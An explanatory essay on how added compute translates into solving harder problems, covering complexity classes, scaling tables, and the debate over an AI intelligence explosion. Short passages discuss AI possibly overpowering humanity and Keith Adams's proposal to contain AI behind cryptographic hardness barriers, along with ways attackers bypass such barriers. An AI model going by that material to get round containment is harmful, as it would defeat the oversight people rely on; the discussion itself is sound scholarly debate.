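# How much added compute translates into harder problems solved

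## What makes one problem harder than another, and how compute is counted

Computational complexity theory studies how much work a problem takes to solve, and how fast that work grows as the problem gets larger. A delivery firm with ten stops can have a computer try every order of visits, about 3.6 million of them. With forty stops, the number of orders has 48 digits, too many for any computer to try. The work also grows steeply in planning, game playing and theorem proving, which AI researchers have long studied. Some writers on AI conclude that adding more computing will bring smaller and smaller gains in ability, while others point to decades of steady improvement as computers became more powerful. They disagree partly about algorithms and hardware, and partly about what to measure.

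### What compute is

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Adding or multiplying two decimal numbers takes one FLOP. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs a little under 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, count operations rather than dollars because the computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially, so equal budgets decades apart buy very different amounts of computation.

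An AI system uses compute at two stages. Developers use training compute once, to produce the model, and the finished system uses inference compute each time it works on a problem. The balance between the two varies a lot. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second, and nearly all of its compute was inference compute, since people had supplied most of its chess knowledge. A language model uses a very large amount of compute in training and then a small amount for each answer. Suppose training takes 10²⁵ FLOP and an answer takes 10¹⁵. After ten billion answers, total inference compute equals training compute. If each of those answers took ten times as much compute, the inference total would be ten times the training total.

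### How cost grows with problem size

Problem size, written n, measures how large an instance is, such as the number of cities on a route, moves in a plan, or entries in a list. How much extra compute helps depends heavily on how the compute required grows with n. The examples below show, for four growth rates, what size of problem someone who could previously manage n = 50 can solve with a thousand times more compute.

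| Cost | A task with that cost | Gain from 1,000 times more compute | Size 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest number in a list | 1,000 times larger | 50,000 |
| n² | Comparing every pair of records in a file | About 32 times larger | About 1,580 |
| n³ | Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the schoolbook way | 10 times larger | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every setting of n on-off switches | Larger by about 10 units | About 60 |

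The first three results come from taking a root. For example, if the work grows as n³, a thousand times more compute multiplies n by 10, the cube root of 1,000. In the last row, each extra switch doubles the work. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a thousand times more compute allows about ten more switches, whether the starting point was 50 or 5,000.

The growth rate depends on the method, so a better method can lower it. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on the blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, traces the exponent for multiplying matrices, the n-by-n tables in the third row. It fell from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to 2.38 by 1990, then by less than a hundredth over the next 36 years. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. If the matrices are large enough for the method to save compute, a thousand times more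 compute can then handle matrices about 22 times larger, compared with 10 times larger when the exponent is 3.

The following month OpenAI proved a lower bound, showing that no method can beat 2.25. Lower bounds are much rarer than new methods, because a proof has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the number.

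### Four classes of problem

Theorists classify problems by the best method that could exist for solving them. The class P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of n, the size of the input. Finding the shortest road route between two towns is in P, and a phone can do it in a moment.

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to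 find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. When generalized to any size, both problems are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest in NP, and a fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in the class. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these, but its solutions need not be quick to check. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities.

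PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Sokoban, the puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes crates onto marked squares, is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. A position takes little memory to store, but the shortest solution may take exponentially many pushes, so even checking it push by push could take too long.

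EXPTIME contains the problems that can be solved in time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. Deciding which side can force a win in chess is EXPTIME-complete if the board can grow to n by n squares and no rule cuts long games short. Ordinary chess is fixed at 64 squares and so has no growth rate, which people often miss when they cite this theorem in discussing computer chess.

Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME contains the one before it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a machine with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems, which implies that EXPTIME is strictly larger than P. Chess on ever larger boards therefore provably has no polynomial-time method. At least one of the four classes must also be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. The claim that P is smaller than NP is a conjecture, and so is the weaker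 claim that P is smaller than PSPACE.

Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. There is less agreement on how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote in late November 2026 that he felt, for the first time, that a proof was not far off. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he does not expect one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

Both had just seen an algebraic version of the question settled. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, and it can be computed in polynomial time. Changing every sign to a plus gives the permanent, which is far harder to compute. Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November that no polynomial-size computation built only from additions and multiplications can produce the permanent, a statement that theorists write as VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow cautions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)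 that such computations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the proof supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes. That seems a sound reading of this result, but it is less reliable as a forecast, since Fortnow concedes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon.

Whether P equals NP matters less in practice than the question's fame suggests. *Computational Complexity* points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and P could differ from NP while existing programs still handle the instances people care about.

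The recent refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, illustrates the same point. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables with a wanted value for each, and it is met if at least one of the three has that value. According to the hypothesis, any method must take time of at least 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows in proportion to n·log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

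That eventually grows more slowly than cn for every c, but at a million variables the expression is still about 97% of n (with logarithms to base 2, and before any constant factor). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the slower growth makes no difference in practice. The algorithm also doesn't improve on the best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

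### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

Most complexity theorems describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size, which can be much harder than a typical one. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps on the worst lists of n items, while merge sort never needs more than about n·log n. Quicksort is still usually faster because such lists are rare, as Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

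The gap between worst-case and actual difficulty is far wider for NP-hard problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found the exact shortest tour for an instance with 85,900 cities. At that size, 2ⁿ steps would be a number with almost 26,000 digits, so the instance was far easier than the worst-case formula suggests. Fortnow, who teaches the subject, writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that a proof of NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try another approach. Large instances can still be hard, because the 85,900-city result is evidence only about that instance and others like it, and people such as cryptographers can deliberately design instances that are hard to solve.

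People can also settle for an answer that is nearly right. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Guarantees that hold for every map, not just this one, are much looser. A method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the best one, provided no detour is ever shorter than the direct road. In 2020, three researchers lowered that factor by one part in 10³⁶.

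For some problems, even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee beyond a certain accuracy. For example, a city might want to place the fewest cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or both. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. The catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Accepting approximate answers helps a great deal on many instances, but for certain problems it does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

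### Whether returns diminish depends on the scale

Returns to extra compute follow two basic patterns. If a problem of size n takes compute proportional to n, n² or n³, the largest solvable size follows a power law (a·Cᵏ, where C is compute), and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10, 3.2 or 2.2 respectively. If the problem takes compute proportional to 2ⁿ, returns are logarithmic (a + b·log C), and each tenfold increase adds about 3.3 units to the largest solvable size. In chess, Thompson and colleagues found logarithmic returns rather than the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and output. A tenfold increase in computing went with 242 more points of Elo, a rating scale on which the same gap between two players always means the same expected score.

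These labels are less reliable than they seem. A hypothetical system could gain 242 Elo with every tenfold increase in compute, measured against one opponent of fixed strength. It could also work on a problem that requires 2ⁿ units of compute, starting from n = 100, and on tasks that take a person three times as long with each step up in difficulty.

| Compute | Largest n solved | Elo relative to opponent | Expected score | Length of task it can do |
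|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −726 | 1.5% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 103 | −484 | 6% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 107 | −242 | 20% | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 110 | 0 | 50% | 27 minutes |
| 10,000 | 113 | +242 | 80% | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 100,000 | 117 | +484 | 94% | 4 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 120 | +726 | 98.5% | 12 hours |

A chart of problem size would look almost flat, because a millionfold increase in compute increases the size by only a fifth. Elo rises linearly from row to row, while task length grows exponentially. The expected score follows an S-curve, as would the percentage of correct answers if exam questions of equal difficulty replaced the opponent. Every column describes the same system, and all the numbers except the 242 are invented.

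The same gains can be logarithmic on one scale and follow a power law on another. A player who is D rating points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The odds, which are that score divided by the opponent's expected score, are 10^(D/400). At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the rating grows logarithmically, but the odds multiply by about four each time, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. Anyone who argues from returns being "only logarithmic" therefore needs a reason for preferring rating points to odds.

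Each of these scales omits something. A problem of size 113 looks barely harder than one of size 110, but it takes about ten times the work. Elo ratings measure players relative to one another, not how far either is from perfect play. They also depend on who plays whom. The strongest chess program of July 2021 was rated 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's record, but top programs now play mostly each other, so the gap compares two groups that seldom play against one another.

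A percentage score depends on which questions are on the exam. On an exam three steps easier, the imagined system would start at 50%, reach 98.5% with a thousand times more compute, and then seem to stop improving. A time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, uses the hours a human would need as a stand-in for difficulty. But some long tasks are merely tedious, and a system that fails half the time may be of no use for a job where failures have serious consequences.

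All of them omit the value of solving the harder problem. For the world tour, the perfect route would shorten the trip by at most one part in two thousand, and few travellers would pay for the enormous amount of computing it can take to find it. In oil exploration, added computing can be worth far more. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing, after allowing for the yearly loss of easy sites. They put the cost of an onshore well at $4.9 million to $8.3 million. By rough arithmetic, a tenfold increase would save $2 million to $3.6 million in failed drilling for each well attempted, so a company that drills many wells could profit even if its computing bill grew quite steeply. The estimate rests on a correlation, and the effect varied substantially between oil companies.

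## The view that computational complexity limits what AI can gain from compute

Writers who apply complexity theory to AI are often responding to a prediction about self-improving machines. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better machine, which could design a better one still, resulting in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay helped popularize the word "Singularity" for this scenario, expected each round of improvement to take less time than the one before. Sceptics reply that each better machine is harder to design, so the gains may shrink from round to round.

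### Why self-improvement might level off

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam suggested that designing a mind might scale the way problems in computational chemistry do. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet exact modelling is still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest of these takes time that grows with the square of the system's size.

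*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's original arithmetic, in which a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work to design, and a designer can do as many units of work as it has units of intelligence. A designer of intelligence 2 can then build only a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of its own. That mind can build one of 1.19, the next is 1.09, and the series shrinks towards 1. This contradicts Naam's premise that the first AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it, because under this rule a team of intelligence 1 could never have built an AI of intelligence 2. The rule also overlooks that an AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

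Naam later corrected the figures. The team, with intelligence 1, managed a design that took 2² = 4 units of work. An AI twice as capable can do 8 units in the same time, so it can build a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83, about 40% above its own. The next gain is 19%, and the series approaches 4, which is double the first AI. The same rule gives very different results for other growth rates:

| Work to design intelligence I | First four AIs (team = 1) | Level approached |
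|---|---|---|
| I | 2, 4, 8, 16 | No limit |
| I^1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| I^1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| I² | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
| I³ | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 |

Only the first row grows forever, and Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the work scales linearly or very close to it. A follow-up essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, made the same point with curves plotted by a reader, Paul Baumbart. But the second row levels off at about two thousand times the intelligence of the entire team, so growth can go very far before it stops. The result depends on an exponent that Naam chose by analogy. In an early rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, which relies on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

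One attempt to justify a steep exponent is *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post that treats designing a general AI as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence. The post conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length, and that evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck. When a commenter pointed out that exponential problems can be easy at practical sizes, the author agreed that human-level AI might still be feasible. So even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't establish at what point the search becomes impractical.

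Naam's model also assumes that each AI gets the same computing budget and the same time as its predecessor. Naam acknowledged that the curves leave out hardware getting faster over time. If compute instead doubles with each generation, the I² rule eventually lets intelligence double with each generation too.

Naam also drew evidence from organizations that already improve their own tools. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. The result was decades of steady doubling, with no sign that the doublings were speeding up.

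A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, updated in January 2018, made a similar case from computer chess. Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, so that the speed of improvement depends on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T·log T, barely faster than a straight line. Starting from an intelligence of 10, a machine that improves at a rate equal to its intelligence reaches about 220,000 after ten units of time, while one that improves at a rate equal to the natural logarithm of its intelligence reaches about 41.

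The post's author found this pattern "very plausible" for machine design but did not claim to know, and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. The chess record is weaker support than it looks, because linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The author calls Elo the natural measure of skill but gives no reason to think that skill at designing machines behaves like an Elo rating rather than like the odds. The chess record also reflects improvements in both hardware and programs, and separating their effects takes controlled experiments.

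*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), makes the most developed version of this case without relying on any theorem about hard problems. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding money and people, as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. An AI doing research might be faster or have a better memory than a human, but Thorstad argues that it would face the same depletion, because the depletion is a feature of the problem.

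Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The need to build chip factories and power plants could similarly slow AI development as a whole. Thompson and colleagues also give evidence that exponential growth in compute went with roughly linear gains in several fields. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

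These points make it hard to assume that growth will keep accelerating, but they are weaker evidence about how far it will go. The drug figures, for instance, show a falling yield per dollar, but a field can still progress rapidly if its budget grows fast enough. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, concludes that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention.

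### Problems that are hard for any solver

A related argument, older than the Singularity debate, concerns whether any machine could do the tasks in question, regardless of whether it can improve itself. In 1973 the Lighthill report, a British review of AI research, blamed disappointing results in theorem proving on the combinatorial explosion, which it described as "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The following year the computer scientist Michael Rabin argued that this explosion was inherent in theorem proving. He and Michael Fischer had studied the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A program can in principle determine whether any statement in that theory is true, but for infinitely many statements even the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write out.

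The philosophers Walter Dean and Naibo build on these results in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*. They take the difficulty of finding proofs, a central goal of mathematics, to be roughly that of deciding whether any given statement follows from given axioms. For many important theories that problem is intractable, and for some no algorithm can solve it. They conclude that significant open questions will remain inherently hard to settle even with AI. They also recognize the main gap in this argument, which is that the theorems concern infinitely many statements while mathematicians care about particular ones.

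*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, as writing that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work at that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". In this view, intelligence is a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, and machines will take over more of them while a growing range of work remains out of their reach. The step from theorems about hard problems to job security is weak, because a problem that is intractable for computers is normally intractable for people too, so its hardness is no reason to hire a person instead.

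Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, applies the same theorems to fears of superintelligence. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that "intelligence" has no definition from which anyone can prove a theorem or calculate a limit. Complexity theory does define hardness, as a property of problems rather than solvers, so its results hold however clever the solver is. Adams proposes that people who want to contain AI should copy cryptographers, who design codes so that an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem. Even without such barriers, Adams expects the hardness of natural problems to limit AI systems much as it limits people.

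Hardness is certainly better defined, but the guarantees are weaker than Adams suggests. Most of them rest on unproved conjectures. Six months after Adams called complexity theory "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice", OpenAI refuted one such conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, though with no practical effect. Attackers can also bypass a hard problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists stolen keys, tampered hardware and software bugs among the methods the US National Security Agency has used against mathematically sound systems.

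### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets out the whole route from complexity classes to effects on the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which rejects the argument, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Most of the important tasks that an intelligent agent faces, human or machine, are in hard classes such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve problems in those classes only at small sizes.
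3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference over the long term.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, all of them together will too.
8. So the gains in the world from AI will be small.

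The conclusion follows if all the premises hold, and critics dispute most of them. Myhrvold and Adams mainly supply the first two. The chess record bears on the third, since it suggests that a great deal of extra compute produces a modest gain in skill. The fourth and fifth concern what a solution is worth, which complexity theory does not address, so they need other support.

In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, a lecture on technology and jobs, Myhrvold (2018) noted that the world had more than 1.2 billion cars and commercial vehicles, which would cost at least $20 trillion to replace. He calculated that even if every new car were self-driving from the next day, such cars would not be a majority on the road until about 2030. This is a good reason to expect delay where physical equipment has to be replaced. It applies much less to software, and Myhrvold noted that technology companies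 can grow very fast in markets without such constraints.

### Runaway growth and advantage over people

This view has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that AI will not improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. The strong version is that AI will have little advantage over people, however much compute it gets.

Naam, the Princeton post and Thorstad defend the weak claim. Naam thinks human-level digital minds are possible and would be "a big deal". Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that growth would then accelerate for long enough to take machines orders of magnitude beyond it. That leaves room for changes most people would find startling. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and regards this as often too slow to count as an explosion.

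Myhrvold came closest to the strong claim, predicting that much work would stay well beyond the reach of automation, but has since moved away from it. GeekWire reported in March 2025 that Myhrvold put human-level AI "three to five miracles" away and expected the field to reach it, perhaps within ten years. Adams falls in between and denies that any machine could have godlike powers, but doesn't estimate how far one might surpass people. Dean and Naibo limit their claim to mathematics.

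A long run of AI systems, each designed by the last on the same computing budget, would be evidence against the weak claim if the gains did not shrink. Fast progress alone would not be enough, because budgets have been growing. Thorstad asks defenders of the Singularity to name a plausible measure of ability that has consistently grown exponentially. The length of task that AI systems can complete is an obvious candidate, since it can grow exponentially while ratings rise linearly. Thorstad would also want a reason to expect the trend to last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off.

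The strong claim is easier to test, because it takes only one important task to count against it, provided the task is in a hard class and machines far outperform people on it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that chess and Go are already such tasks, and Myhrvold had used both as examples of what machines do well. An AI would provide strong evidence against Adams's version if it broke a well-designed code by solving the underlying problem, without a stolen key or a software bug.

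In mathematics, Dean and Naibo's own test was a headline announcing an automated proof of a significant open question. The automated successes they examined had settled statements that a computer could confirm by finding a single example, and they considered none of those questions significant. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, another sceptical post, describes a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures of Paul Erdős, one of which AI had disproved, and the Millennium Problems, which include P versus NP. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, is difficult to group with the Erdős conjectures, and no search through examples could have confirmed it. The theorems about proof search in general still hold, but they no longer give much reason to expect that the particular questions mathematicians care about will stay out of AI's reach.

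## The view that complexity theory says little about AI capability

Theorems about hard problems limit people as well as machines, and people get a great deal done anyway. In *P =? NP*, a 2017 survey, Aaronson points out that if P differs from NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers. Machines could overpower humanity without solving every NP problem quickly. They would only have to be smarter than people and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution produced, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

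Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers the numbered argument premise by premise. The argument needs every premise, so one false premise defeats it, though its conclusion could still be true for another reason. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, goes further, claiming that we can learn nothing practical from complexity theory about the limits of AI or of people.

### Ways around a hard problem

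The first two premises are that most important tasks belong to hard classes and that agents can solve such problems only at small sizes. The theorems behind these premises apply to methods that give the exact answer on every instance. People with a real task can usually accept an approximate answer or a method that fails on some instances.

Programs can accept a tiny chance of error. Software that makes encryption keys needs very large prime numbers, and it tests each candidate using randomly chosen numbers. A candidate that is not prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 50 rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. But randomness mainly saves time. Most theorists believe it cannot bring a hard problem within polynomial time, and in 2002 three computer scientists found a polynomial-time method for testing whether a number is prime that uses no randomness.

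A method can also be slow only on contrived inputs. Manufacturers use the simplex method to find the cheapest production plan within limits such as available labour and materials. The number of steps grows exponentially on specially built examples, but the method usually solves real problems in reasonable time.

Accepting a nearly optimal answer often saves the most work. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, who writes route-finding programs, received the distances between 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour he had a tour of all the bars that was only 0.09% longer than the shortest possible one, and by the next day he had the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, proving that no shorter tour exists took about three months and used about 44 years of processor time.

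Nobody has found a provably shortest route for the 1,904,711-city world tour. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a record from October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata cut 44 metres off the previous best. Since that tour is within 0.05% of optimal, even a perfect solver could shorten the 7.5-million-kilometre trip by at most about 3,500 kilometres. Approximation makes the task feasible, but it also supports the third and fourth premises here, because the best possible solver would barely beat today's programs.

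Special structure in the input can also make a problem easier. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs more than 18 million comparisons for some lists of a million items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through the list once and count how many papers got each mark. Sometimes people can make the task itself easier. A robot that gets lost in a cluttered warehouse does much better once the owner puts barcodes on the floor.

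Overlooking structure can undermine even a formal proof. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. They imagined an engineer who collects examples of how people respond to situations and must find a program of limited size that predicts the responses somewhat better than chance. They argued that a fast way to do this could also determine whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, a problem already known to be intractable.

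Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails because it allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, whether or not a person could have produced it. The same reasoning would show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour is much more regular than the proof assumes. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not that it must be feasible.

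These ways around hardness don't always work. Aaronson notes that for many NP problems, even finding a reasonable approximation is NP-hard, and adds in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the optimal answer often leads to the hard instances. Aaronson also suspects that experience makes NP problems look easier than they are, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. One example in Aaronson's survey is a brute-force search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, among all proofs of up to a billion lines.

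In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Brute force could not have found it, because even with only two options for each line, the number of candidates would have more than five million digits. The search that Aaronson described is still infeasible, but mathematicians now have the proof it was meant to find.

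### Equal limits, unequal reach

The third premise is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Complexity classes describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, and they leave out constant factors such as hardware speed and code efficiency. Two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can therefore differ a thousandfold in speed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that such speedups let the faster agent handle inputs several times larger.

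That is true when the compute required grows as a power of the problem size n. When it grows as 2ⁿ, a thousand times more compute raises the largest solvable n by only about ten, so the third premise still mostly holds.

Better heuristics can do more than added compute, because they change how fast the required compute grows with the length of a plan. Suppose one agent has to consider two options at every step, while another has good enough judgement to narrow them to 1.1 on average. The compute needed to plan n steps ahead grows as 2ⁿ for the first agent and 1.1ⁿ for the second, which are both exponential. With enough compute for the first agent to plan 60 steps ahead, the second can plan 436.

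The Waterloo team's work shows how much method can matter within a single problem. In 2018 the team finished proving that a tour of 49,687 British pubs was the shortest possible, which took about 250 years of processor time. The Korean tour has far more stops but took less than a fifth as long. The team had spent more effort on each branch of the search, and the number of subproblems fell from 557,271 to 2,121. They wondered whether they had been lucky with the Korean map but could not run enough trials to find out.

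### What a small advantage is worth

The fourth premise, that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward, depends on how performance is rewarded. A player who wins 55% of games earns 22% more than the opponent if each game carries its own prize. If they play 101 games for a single prize, the better player wins it about 84% of the time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar calculation for Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's expected score in one game was 94%, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match if there are no draws.

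Thin profit margins have a similar effect. A shipping company that keeps 3% of its revenue as profit can raise that profit by about a third if better routes cut its costs by 1%.

Branwen also uses a comparison with animals to argue that returns can diminish and still have enormous consequences. People have 113 times as many neurons as cats and may not be 113 times as clever, but they have remade the planet. The comparison is only suggestive, because there is no agreed scale for comparing cats with people, and because language and culture let people build on earlier generations' work.

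The fifth premise, that slightly larger rewards make little difference over the long term, leaves out compounding. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task that fails at the first mistake. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so the longest task it can complete half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

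| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and makes tasks ten times as long feasible. But it also requires making a tenth as many errors, which may be very difficult, so the improvement is small only when measured in percentage points.

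The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task simple enough to check this. They supplied a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. The models became less accurate as the task went on, and less accurate still when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so accuracy on a single step was a poor guide to how long a task a model could complete. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and the best one tested in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

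Compounding also matters less when mistakes are easy to notice and fix, because the weaker system still finishes, just later. If a task includes a step that neither system can do, being better at the other steps doesn't help. And compounding can be slow. A company that grows 1% a year faster than a rival of the same starting size is only 64% larger after fifty years, and takes 231 years to become ten times larger. A 10% advantage shortens that to 24 years.

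The seventh premise is that if each AI has only small effects, all of them together will too. This leaves out how easily people can copy software. A human Go champion trains for fifteen years or more and is one of millions of children who learn the game, whereas anyone with the hardware can run another copy of a champion program. A thousand copies can do a thousand separate jobs, so their small effects can add up to a large one.

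Copies help less with a single hard question. If 101 copies are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that combining many parallel answers did not match the gains from using a larger model.

### Protein structure prediction

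Both sides have used proteins as an example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Naam cited folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard, and theorists have proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in simplified models. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

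AlphaFold 2's success refutes the inference that an NP-hard problem must be out of reach for AI, but it does not contradict the theorems. AlphaFold 2 learned from more than a hundred thousand protein shapes that laboratories had already worked out. It relies heavily on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It also predicts the finished shape without simulating how the chain folds, which avoids much of the physics that makes exact modelling take so much computation. Its success does not show that a computer could quickly find the best fold for an arbitrary chain.

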